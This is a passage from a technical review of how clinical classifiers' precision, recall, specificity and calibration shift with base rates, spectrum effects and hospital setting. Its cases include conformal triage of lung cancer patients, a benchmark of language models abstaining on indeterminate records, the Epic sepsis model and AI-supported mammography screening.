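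They attribute this to poor calibration among patients who have the condition. MedFuse's average calibration error was 2% overall but 49% among those patients, and conditions with higher error in this group had worse results after deferral. The same pattern appeared in two other models that combined records and X-rays.

However, calibration error in the positive class can be high even when the probabilities are right. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it gives each sick patient a 90% probability of being healthy, so its calibration error is 90% among the sick and 10% among the healthy. For one of the 25 conditions, MedFuse had errors of 90% in the positive class and 7% in the negative class, with an overall error of 1%. Figures like these may mostly reflect a rare condition that the model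 can hardly detect.

Class acceptance ratios suggest another explanation for the worse results. A prediction is most uncertain at a probability of 0.5. When a condition is rare, most patients have predicted probabilities far below 0.5, and the patients nearest 0.5 are often those at highest risk. Deferring the most uncertain patients therefore removes many of the sick patients the model could have detected and leaves the sick patients with low predicted probabilities.

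Lechuga López and colleagues found that giving positive cases more weight in training raised the average AUROC under deferral to 0.764, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. All their results come from one intensive-care dataset.

### Releasing lung cancer patients without review

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* tested a system that was corrected for a lower base rate and could release patients without human review, flag them as urgent or defer to a clinician. Its models predicted whether lung cancer patients would die within 24 months. In the training cohort, 59.8% of 420 patients did, compared with 22.8% (28 of 123) in the new cohort. The study used old records, so no patient was actually released.

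The system made these decisions by conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of plausible outcomes. For each calibration patient, whose outcome is known, it calculates an error equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It then sets a threshold so that about 90% of those errors fall at or below it. A new patient's set includes each outcome whose error would not exceed the threshold. The system releases a patient if the set contains only survival and flags one if it contains only death. If the set contains both outcomes or neither, the system defers.

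If new patients resemble the calibration patients, the set should contain the true outcome for at least 90% of them. Marginal coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the true outcome.

A pooled threshold is calibrated on all patients together, most of whom survived, so it can reach 90% coverage while missing many deaths. Up to 10% of patients may have a prediction set that omits the true outcome, and all of them could be patients who died. That would be 44% of deaths at a base rate of 22.8%, and it could be every death at a base rate of 10% or lower. Classwise thresholds avoid this by calibrating separately on deaths and survivors, with a 90% target for each.

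The audit divided the new cohort at random 200 times. Each time it used 31 patients to correct the probabilities, 31 to set the thresholds and 61 to test the result. These are the averages for a model based on clinical data:

| | Patients sent to human review | Patients who died, released without review |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold, original probabilities | 100% | 0% |
| Pooled threshold, corrected probabilities | 42.5% | 39.0% |
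| Classwise thresholds | 95.6% | 1.7% |

Human review here covers both flagged and deferred patients. Correcting the probabilities cut this review by more than half, but the system then released about five of the 14 patients who died in a typical test group. Marginal coverage fell only from 0.917 to 0.910, so a hospital that monitored only coverage and workload would have seen a clear improvement.

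Classwise thresholds prevented most of these releases, but mainly by sending almost everyone to review. One reason was that the calibration group had too few deaths. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the *k*th smallest error, where *k* is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and *n* is the number of calibration patients in the class. With eight deaths, *k* is nine, but there are only eight errors. The system then includes death in every patient's set and can't release anyone. Setting a threshold requires at least nine deaths, but the calibration groups had only seven on average, and 77% of the random splits had eight or fewer.

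The minimum number of events grows with the required coverage, to 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. When a condition affects 5% of patients, a hospital needs about 180 calibration patients to get nine events on average.

Increasing the calibration set to 61 patients left only 1% of splits with too few deaths, but the system still sent 85% of patients to review and released 6.6% of those who died. The audit attributes the heavy review load to the scarcity of deaths. The model's weak discrimination (AUROC 0.69) probably contributed too.

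A second model, based on scan features, released 41% of the patients who died, with or without the correction. A pooled threshold can therefore be unsafe even without it.

The evidence comes from one small cohort of 123 patients, whom all 200 splits reused. The researchers had excluded 88 others because of incomplete data or follow-up. The result for the corrected pooled rule also varied widely between splits, and in one split in twenty the rule released about 77% or more of the patients who died. The audit shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in other hospitals.

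### When "indeterminate" is the correct answer

With an ordinary reject option, no case truly belongs to a "deferred" class, but in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) some cases do. The researchers gave 16 language-model systems 750 cases from real hospital records, each with a question such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems could answer yes, no, "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". In the kidney example, data are lacking if nobody measured the patient's creatinine after the scan. The case is ambiguous if the patient was already on long-term dialysis, because the usual creatinine thresholds then don't apply.

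Deferral therefore has a precision and a recall of its own. The published percentages fit 123 cases that lacked data, 27 that were ambiguous and 600 with a yes or no answer. Here are the results for four of the systems:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.1% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Lack of data: precision / recall | 63% / 59% | 60% / 66% | 57% / 77% | 53% / 33% |
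| Ambiguous: precision / recall | 65% / 56% | 57% / 63% | 65% / 41% | 29% / 56% |
| Indeterminate cases answered yes or no | 38.7% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 55.3% |
| Yes-or-no cases called indeterminate | 7.7% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 systems, but it gave definite answers to indeterminate cases almost twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Opus 5 and MiniMax M3 deferred equally often on cases with a yes or no answer. Opus 5 wrongly gave definite answers to 32% of the indeterminate cases and MiniMax M3 to 55%, but their overall rates of definite answers, 78% and 83%, differ by only five points.

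In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had confusion caused by liver failure, and the systems had to decide whether the record confirmed or ruled out the usual triggers. Nobody had tested the fluid in the patient's abdomen, so an infection there remained possible. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%.

Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little. All 16 were more likely to answer an indeterminate case (21% to 55% of the time) than to defer one with a definite answer (7% to 17%). But four times as many cases had definite answers, so the lower rate can still produce more errors. Opus 5 wrongly answered 48 indeterminate cases and needlessly deferred 63 with definite answers. It deferred 165 cases in total, slightly more than the 150 that were indeterminate, so it deferred enough cases, but many were the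 wrong ones.

The benchmark also has a 148-case subset in which 36% of cases are indeterminate, compared with 20% in the full set. Chatrath and colleagues warn against comparing per-class results between the two sets. Accuracy was lower on the subset for all 16 systems, even though both sets of results come from the same answers. GPT-5.5 fell from 76.1% to 70.9%. Reweighting its full results to the subset's mix of definite, data-lacking and ambiguous cases gives about 72.5%, so the mix accounts for most of the drop. Chance and the choice of cases within each class could explain the rest.

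The reference verdicts are imperfect too. Three language-model systems produced them by majority vote, and one of the three used GPT-5.5, which the benchmark also evaluates. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with 64 of 70 verdicts, though they worked from the evidence the models had found.

Even the full set does not have a hospital's base rates, because the researchers balanced the kinds of cases. If both forms of "indeterminate" count as one class, Opus 5's deferrals have a precision of 62% on the benchmark. In a hospital where only 5% of cases were indeterminate, the same error rates would give a precision of 25%, so three of every four deferred cases would have a definite answer in the record.

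## Reviews of diagnostic tests: whether recall and specificity stay constant

Every projection from an old test set to a new base rate assumes that recall and specificity stay the same. They do so only if both the sick and the healthy patients in the new clinic resemble those in the old study. Researchers have warned since the 1970s that this is often untrue, though *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, tells readers to treat both measures as "inherently stable" for all practical purposes and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts. Later reviews have measured how much recall and specificity vary.

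### Milder disease and look-alike conditions

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein tried to explain why many diagnostic tests that had first seemed promising proved worthless. They identified two main problems. Some studies included too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients, and some did not keep the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis. Either problem can make a test look better than it is. One example was the test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein in the blood that can indicate colorectal cancer.

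Researchers call the first problem spectrum bias or the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) prefer "effect" because the differences in test performance between groups are real. Mild disease is harder to detect, so recall falls when a clinic sees earlier cases. Specificity falls when more of the patients without the disease have a similar condition. For example, a blood test for heart failure measures B-type natriuretic peptide, which kidney failure can also raise.

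Recall can vary greatly with disease severity, as it does for the CEA test in colorectal cancer. *Circulating tumor DNA methylation marker MYO1-G for diagnosis and monitoring* reports that the test detected none of 3 cancers at stage I, 9 of 32 at stage II (28%), 35 of 85 at stage III (41%) and 123 of 185 at stage IV (67%). Overall recall was 55%, mainly because most of the patients had stage IV cancer. CancerNetwork describes an earlier review in which recall also rose with stage, from 36% at stages I and II to 74% at stage III and 83% at stage IV.

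Now suppose a screening program gives the test to 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer: 60 at stage II, 30 at stage III and 10 at stage IV. The table adds one change at a time:

| | Original study | Cancer rarer | Cancer rarer and milder | Also more look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With / without cancer | 305 / 307 | 100 / 9,900 | 100 / 9,900 | 100 / 9,900 |
| Cancers found / missed | 167 / 138 | 55 / 45 | 36 / 64 | 36 / 64 |
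| False alarms | 9 | 290 | 290 | 785 |
| Recall | 55% | 55% | 36% | 36% |
| Specificity | 97% | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| Precision | 95% | 16% | 11% | 4% |

The "cancer rarer" column shows the usual projection. It accounts for most of the drop in precision but none of the drop in recall, so the program would miss 19 more cancers than expected. The last column assumes that other illnesses cause a positive result in another 5% of people without cancer. The original study could not measure this because its comparison group was made up of normal controls.

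The recall estimates for each stage are uncertain. Only 32 patients had stage II cancer, so the 95% interval for recall at that stage is about 16% to 45%. The effect of the milder mix of cancers also depends on the test. For a tumor DNA test evaluated in the same study, recall would fall from 82% to 71%.

Enriched test sets are especially prone to spectrum effects. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that researchers who sample sick and healthy people separately tend to select clearer cases than doctors see in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopedic clinic, and reports 97% recall and 97% specificity. Another tests the general population and reports 72% recall and 92% specificity. At a base rate of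 10%, precision is 78% using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. Adjusting the first study's precision for the base rate therefore corrects only part of the error.

### When disease is a cutoff on a continuous scale

Many diagnoses divide a continuous trait into two classes. For example, doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose reaches a certain level. Patients near the cutoff are the easiest to misclassify, and their share of each class varies between populations.

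In 1997, Brenner and Gefeller modeled how recall and specificity change with the base rate. Their model predicts that recall rises and specificity falls as the condition becomes more common. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Brenner and Gefeller found recall may depend on the base rate about as strongly as precision does.

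A simple example shows why. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of clear cases wrong and 30% of borderline ones, whether the patient is sick or healthy:

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy / borderline healthy | 300 / 200 | 800 / 100 |
| Borderline sick / clearly sick | 200 / 300 | 70 / 30 |
| Base rate | 50% | 10% |
| Recall | 87% | 78% |
| Specificity | 87% | 95% |
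| Precision | 87% | 63% |

In general practice, most sick patients are borderline cases and most healthy patients are clearly healthy. Projecting from the specialist clinic's recall and specificity would give a precision of 42%. This overestimates recall. It also underestimates precision, because when most patients are healthy, the higher specificity in general practice raises precision more than the lower recall reduces it.

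Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a similar situation with a continuous trait and an imperfect measurement of it. As they moved the whole population up or down the scale, recall and specificity varied by 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. Recall can also differ between populations with the same base rate. At a base rate of 20%, recall was 85% and specificity 95% in this simulation, compared with 98% and 99% when they instead simulated two well-separated groups.

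### Selective confirmation and imperfect diagnoses

In *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig distinguish real causes of this variation, such as spectrum effects, from artefacts of the way a study establishes who is sick. These artefacts can make recall appear to change when the classifier performs as before.

One artefact is incomplete verification, which Begg and McNeil (1988) include in their review of biases in studies of radiology tests. Suppose a classifier with 80% recall and 90% specificity examines 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick. Doctors perform a biopsy on all 170 patients it flags but on only a tenth of the others, and the researchers analyze only patients who had a biopsy:

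| | All patients | Patients with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| True positives / false negatives | 80 / 20 | 80 / 2 |
| False positives / true negatives | 90 / 810 | 90 / 81 |
| Base rate | 10% | 32% |
| Recall | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |
| Precision | 47% | 47% |

Confirming the diagnosis in only some patients raised the apparent base rate and recall and lowered the apparent specificity. Precision is still correct because every flagged patient had a biopsy.

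The reference standard may also be wrong. Take the classifier from the running example, with 90% recall and 90% specificity, and suppose the reference diagnosis is correct for 95% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones, with errors unrelated to the classifier's. At a base rate of 50%, the classifier's measured recall is 86%. At a base rate of 5%, it is 50%, because half of the patients whom the reference calls sick are actually healthy. A hospital that saw this drop might wrongly conclude the classifier had become worse.

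### Telling annotation shift from base-rate shift

Hospitals may also label the same patients differently. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026), a Delft University of Technology thesis, defines annotation shift as a change in the probability of each label given the patient's true condition. Like a base-rate shift, it can change the share of patients labeled as sick, so a hospital can't tell from that share alone which shift has occurred.

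The thesis combines three checks. The first is to train a program to predict which hospital an image came from. If the program does no better than chance, differences between scanners become a less likely explanation. The second is to compare how often each hospital uses each label. The third is to train a model at each hospital and test it at the other.

The third check can reveal a difference in labeling because the errors go in opposite directions. Suppose radiologists label borderline hips as arthritic at hospital A and as healthy at hospital B. A model trained at A will flag hips labeled healthy at B, so its specificity there will look poor. A model trained at B will miss hips labeled arthritic at A, so its recall there will look poor.

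In experiments on synthetic data and X-rays of osteoarthritis, Ianatchkova found that annotation shift produced a different pattern of errors than changes in base rate or imaging did. But the method can only make annotation shift more or less plausible, since the patients' true condition is usually unknown. Changes can also cancel out. A hospital with sicker patients and stricter radiologists may assign each label as often as another hospital does. Having radiologists from both hospitals label the same images would be a more direct test.

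### What the reviews found

In 2013, Leeflang and colleagues used 23 meta-analyses, each combining studies of one diagnostic test, to model how recall and specificity varied with the base rate across the studies of each test. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that the association was statistically significant in about a third of the meta-analyses. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point increase in the base rate, while recall showed no consistent pattern.

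Some of the differences were as large as 40 points. In the studies of CT scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), estimated recall rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as the base rate rose from 25% to 82%.

Murad and colleagues analyzed many more studies, 6,909 from 552 meta-analyses. They excluded case-control studies, whose base rates are artificial, and adjusted for test type, condition, setting and risk of bias. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest base rates with the quarter with the lowest. The odds of detecting a sick patient were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high. A test with 90% recall and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would therefore have about 93% recall and 81% specificity in the highest,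 and its false-positive rate would nearly double.

They also compared studies with base rates of 26–50% to those with base rates of 25% or less. If the running example followed the average difference between these groups, its recall would fall from 90% to 87% when the base rate fell from 50% to 5%, and its specificity would rise from 90% to 93%. Its precision would then be 40%, instead of the 32% that the usual projection gives.

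A hospital shouldn't use these averages as a correction, because individual tests differ too much. The error from developers' enriched test sets may also be in the other direction, as in the bacterial infection example, where the projected precision was too high.

Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, compared patients before and after referral to a specialist. They reanalyzed 156 studies of 13 tests. The usual expectation is that recall is lower and specificity higher before referral, when disease is typically milder and rarer. None of the 13 tests followed that pattern:

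| Before referral, compared with after | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Higher recall, lower specificity | 7 |
| Higher recall, higher specificity | 2 |
| Lower recall, lower specificity | 4 |
| Lower recall, higher specificity (expected) | 0 |

For example, recall was 21 percentage points higher before referral than after it for a rapid influenza test, but 22 points lower for ultrasound for sinusitis. Many of the differences could be due to chance, since some comparisons included only three studies from one of the settings. Seven of the tests were signs or symptoms, such as weight loss, which are less like classifiers than laboratory tests or scans are.

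These results do not necessarily contradict those of Murad and colleagues, because referral and base rate are different things. General practitioners treat most influenza themselves, and the base rate in those studies was higher before referral. Vijfschagt and colleagues also suggest that general practitioners may have a lower threshold for calling a finding abnormal when they fear missing a cancer, which would raise recall and lower specificity even with identical patients. Software with a fixed threshold would not do this, although doctors' habits could still affect the labels used to evaluate it.

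For some tests, recall and specificity change very little with the base rate. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay*, a meta-analysis of a test for a bacterial infection of the bowel, found average recall of 99% and specificity of 96% in studies with base rates below 15%, and 97% and 95% in studies with higher ones. The test detects genetic material from the bacterium, which may leave fewer borderline cases than a judgment about severity does. However, specificity varied widely among the low-base-rate studies, so the similar averages do not guarantee similar results at every hospital.

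All these reviews show associations across studies but can't establish what caused them. The base rate cannot be the direct cause, but a high one may indicate that patients are sicker, that doctors confirmed diagnoses selectively or that researchers chose another threshold. Selective biopsies alone can produce the higher recall and lower specificity that Murad and colleagues found at higher base rates. They could not separate these explanations with their data, partly because few reviews had examined them. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews they drew on explicitly discussed spectrum effects, and only seven analyzed results by base rate.

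### Diagnosis and prognosis

How likely recall and specificity are to carry over also depends on what the classifier predicts. Flores and colleagues point out that label shift is plausible when the disease produces the data. This is usually the case in diagnosis. For example, pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. In prognosis, the data come before the outcome. Age and cholesterol help determine who will have a heart attack, so a new clinic is more likely to differ in its patients' ages and cholesterol levels than in the outcome alone.

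van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proved what follows in each case. If only the base rate of the disease changes, recall, specificity and AUROC stay the same but calibration does not. If only the patients' characteristics change, a perfectly calibrated model remains calibrated, but its recall and specificity generally change.

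For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns each patient a 5%, 20% or 50% risk of a heart attack and flags those with a risk of at least 20%:

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% / 20% / 50% risk | 200 / 400 / 400 | 800 / 150 / 50 |
| Base rate | 29% | 9.5% |
| Recall | 97% | 58% |
| Specificity | 27% | 84% |
| Precision | 35% | 28% |

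Projecting precision in general practice from the specialist clinic's recall and specificity would give 12%, less than half the true value. Correcting the probabilities for the lower base rate would also introduce an error, changing a correct risk of 20% to 6%. Estimating the correction from labeled patients in the new clinic, as the lung cancer audit did, avoids this problem, because the estimate should be close to zero if the probabilities are already right.

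Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular prediction models. The variance of the relative change in AUROC between the original study and later validations was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). This supports the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The data also included no calibration measurements, so van Amsterdam could not test the other half of the prediction.

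Many models fit neither case exactly. A model for diagnosing heart attacks may use both chest pain, which a heart attack causes, and age, which makes a heart attack more likely. Other predictors share a cause with the disease. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so if the number of smokers changes, the calibration, recall and specificity of a model that predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers may all change.

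The theory also changes how to read a validation study. Van Amsterdam argues that if a diagnostic model has the same AUROC and calibration at two hospitals, the hospitals probably have similar patients, so the result is little evidence that the model will work elsewhere. A stable AUROC with changed calibration is better evidence, because it suggests that the model still separated sick from healthy patients at a different base rate.

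## Observed performance in new hospitals and in routine use

Reviews of many studies can't show what will happen to one classifier when it moves to a new hospital, but researchers have followed several classifiers through such a move. The odds formula helps explain the results because it splits any change in the odds that a flagged patient is sick into a change in the base rate and a change in the likelihood ratio.

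### An unusual artery on knee MRI

In up to 6% of people, an artery of the lower leg branches off higher than usual and runs close to the back of the shinbone, where a surgeon can injure it. In *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, Aihara, de Barros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect this variant. They searched a Brazilian outpatient company's radiology reports for cases and added randomly chosen scans. Of the resulting 2,315 scans, 38% showed the variant. They tested the network without changing its threshold at a public university hospital, where 6% of scans showed the variant.

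The middle column below keeps the internal recall and specificity and changes only the base rate:

| | Internal test | Internal results projected to new base rate | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 36.5% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| True / false positives | 162 / 3 | 35 / 6 | 35 / 18 |
| Recall | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Flag rate | 36% | 7% | 9% |
| Precision | 98% | 86% | 66% |

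The internal counts are the ones that fit the published percentages. The external counts cover 590 scans, although the paper lists 618 external patients.

The lower base rate alone would have reduced precision from 98% to 86%. The further drop to 66% came from the false-positive rate, which tripled from 1.0% to 3.2%. The false-positive rate accounts for more of the drop when calculated in this order, but if it changes first, precision falls only to 95%, and the base rate accounts for the rest. The order doesn't affect how much each change contributes to the odds that a positive prediction is correct. These odds fell from 54 to about 2, a factor of 28, of which the base rate contributed a factor of 9 and the likelihood ratio a factor of 3.

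Aihara and colleagues suggest several reasons for the extra false positives. The university hospital had sicker patients with more complex images, and possibly poorer image quality because of older scanners and a heavier workload. In one case the network mistook a harmless high branching point for the variant. Chance may also have contributed. With only three internal false positives, the 95% interval for the internal false-positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 3%, so the projected precision ranges from 68% to 97%.

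A radiologist using the network at the university hospital would have had to recheck 53 scans, a modest number, to find 35 of the 36 variants. But the base rate there was 6%, at the top of the published range for this variant, which starts at 0.4%. At a base rate of 1%, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 23%.

### Precision can fall when the base rate rises

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection of the bowel. The paper compared the model's performance on past records from 2019–20 with its live predictions at the same hospital in 2020–21. The base rate rose from 0.62% to 0.70%, which should have raised precision from 3.6% to about 4.1%. But precision fell to 2.6%, so a hospital acting on the predictions would have had to follow up about 38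 patients per infection instead of 28.

The base rate explains none of that drop. To look for other causes, Ötles and colleagues extracted the 2020–21 data a second time, from the research database that had supplied the old records. This gave them three results to compare:

| | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
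| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

Only the time period changes between the first two columns, and only the data system changes between the last two. The AUROC rose slightly in the later year and fell only with the live data. The Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities, worsened mainly between the two years.

Patients' medication histories were incomplete in the live data because recent prescriptions took time to reach the database. Replacing the live histories with the research version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the year. The live system also failed to run on ten days.

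The overall drop in AUROC was small enough to be due to chance, and there were fewer than 200 infections in each year. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in precision came from the data system. Still, a hospital that attributed the change to its patients might have retrained the model when it needed to repair a data feed.

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 studies of clinical models over time. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, but discrimination, the ability to separate sick from healthy patients, worsened in only 3 of 12. A base-rate shift would produce this pattern, and eight of the studies reported a change in how often the outcome occurred. All three studies in which discrimination worsened used data from the same Boston hospital. The review included only studies that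 had tried to correct for changes over time, so it can't show how common such changes are.

*External Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Schizophrenia Classification* (He, Sakuma and colleagues, 2024) reports that a classifier's precision fell from 64% in an online survey to 48% in a psychiatric clinic, although the base rate rose from 11% to 41%. If recall and specificity had stayed at the survey's 56% and 96%, precision would have risen to 91%. Recall improved to 75%, but specificity fell to 44%. In an extreme example of a spectrum effect, the survey's negative cases were healthy people, while the clinic's were patients with other psychiatric conditions, mostly depression and bipolar disorder.

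### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to infection. Epic, an electronic health record software company, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals about it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

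At the threshold used in that test, recall was 33% and precision 12%. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8. Even if half the patients had had sepsis, precision would have been only 64%, so the low base rate was not the main problem.

A base-rate shift could not explain the difference in AUROC either. Part of it may come from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in later tests of the model at other hospitals.

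Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each so that recall was 60%. The flag rates and the last row below are calculated from their figures:

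| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Recall including excluded sepsis cases | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's base rate but higher precision. Projecting from Michigan's results would have given MetroHealth a precision of 6%, less than a third of the precision observed there. The likelihood ratio was about four times as high at MetroHealth, which more than offset the lower base rate.

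Differences in hospital stays probably explain much of this. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, so many of their patients made only brief emergency visits. These patients lower the base rate, but they also raise specificity because they are easy to recognize as free of sepsis. Patients at Michigan and Oregon stayed longer and had a median of 93 and 83 scores per stay, compared with 16 and 11 at Emory and MetroHealth. A stay counted as flagged if any score reached the threshold, so longer stays gave the model more chances to raise a false alarm. Wong and colleagues also think sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in the hospital than when it begins outside it.

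The last row of the table includes patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded these patients because Epic advises against using the model's scores then. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model is described as a classifier that defers, its acceptance ratio for sepsis patients there was 70%, and its recall over all sepsis patients was 42%.

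Wong and colleagues ran the old and new versions on the same patients, so a difference in base rates could not affect the comparison. At 60% recall, the old version's precision was 7% to 14%, about half the new version's.

### One set of patients, several base rates

The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version at nine hospitals in Massachusetts without showing its scores to clinicians. The study compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, common in research; SEP-1, used for reporting hospital quality; and the Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health surveillance.

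| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The model was best at separating septic from non-septic patients under SEP-1, but its AUPRC was higher under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore report different base rates and precision if they used different definitions.

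Measured performance also depends on which patients a study includes. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that did not lead to admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The figures for admitted patients are the relevant ones for a hospital planning to use the model on its wards.

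The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so researchers can also evaluate individual scores instead of whole hospital stays. When Wong and colleagues counted a high score as correct if sepsis followed within 12 hours, precision was only 3% to 5%. The base rate is much lower for scores than for stays because few scores come shortly before the onset of sepsis.

### Alerts and the people who answer them

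Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold balancing recall and specificity flagged 21% of encounters. Recall was 82% and precision 11%, so staff would have had to evaluate almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. In the four-system study, counting individual scores with a 12-hour limit gave 21 to 35 alerts per case. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

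The number of alerts can also change suddenly. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the first version's alerts, with at most one per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

Some of that increase came from hospitals canceling elective surgery, which removed many relatively healthy patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the flag rate would have risen to 14% with no additional alerts. The rest of the increase came from 410 more alerts a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

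Those extra alerts may have been correct, because many COVID-19 patients were very ill. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their data can't show whether sepsis or false alarms had become more common. The flag-rate formula can't distinguish these explanations either, because it assumes label shift, which is unlikely when a new infectious disease appears.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. They also note that many hospitals' responses to sepsis alerts were designed for bacterial infections and might not suit patients with COVID-19.

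### Breast cancer screening at its natural base rate

A Swedish trial tested AI on women who came for routine breast screening rather than on an enriched test set. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists made the final decisions, so the results describe the whole procedure, not the AI alone.

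Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported how many women the radiologists called back for more tests and how many of them had cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the cancers that came to light between screenings or within two years. (Screening programs use "recall" for calling a woman back, but here it keeps its usual meaning of sensitivity.)

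| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found later | 82 | 93 |
| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Precision was about 30% at the base rate of less than 1%, so about seven in ten women called back did not have cancer. The same recall and specificity would give a precision of 98% in a test set with equal numbers of women with and without cancer.

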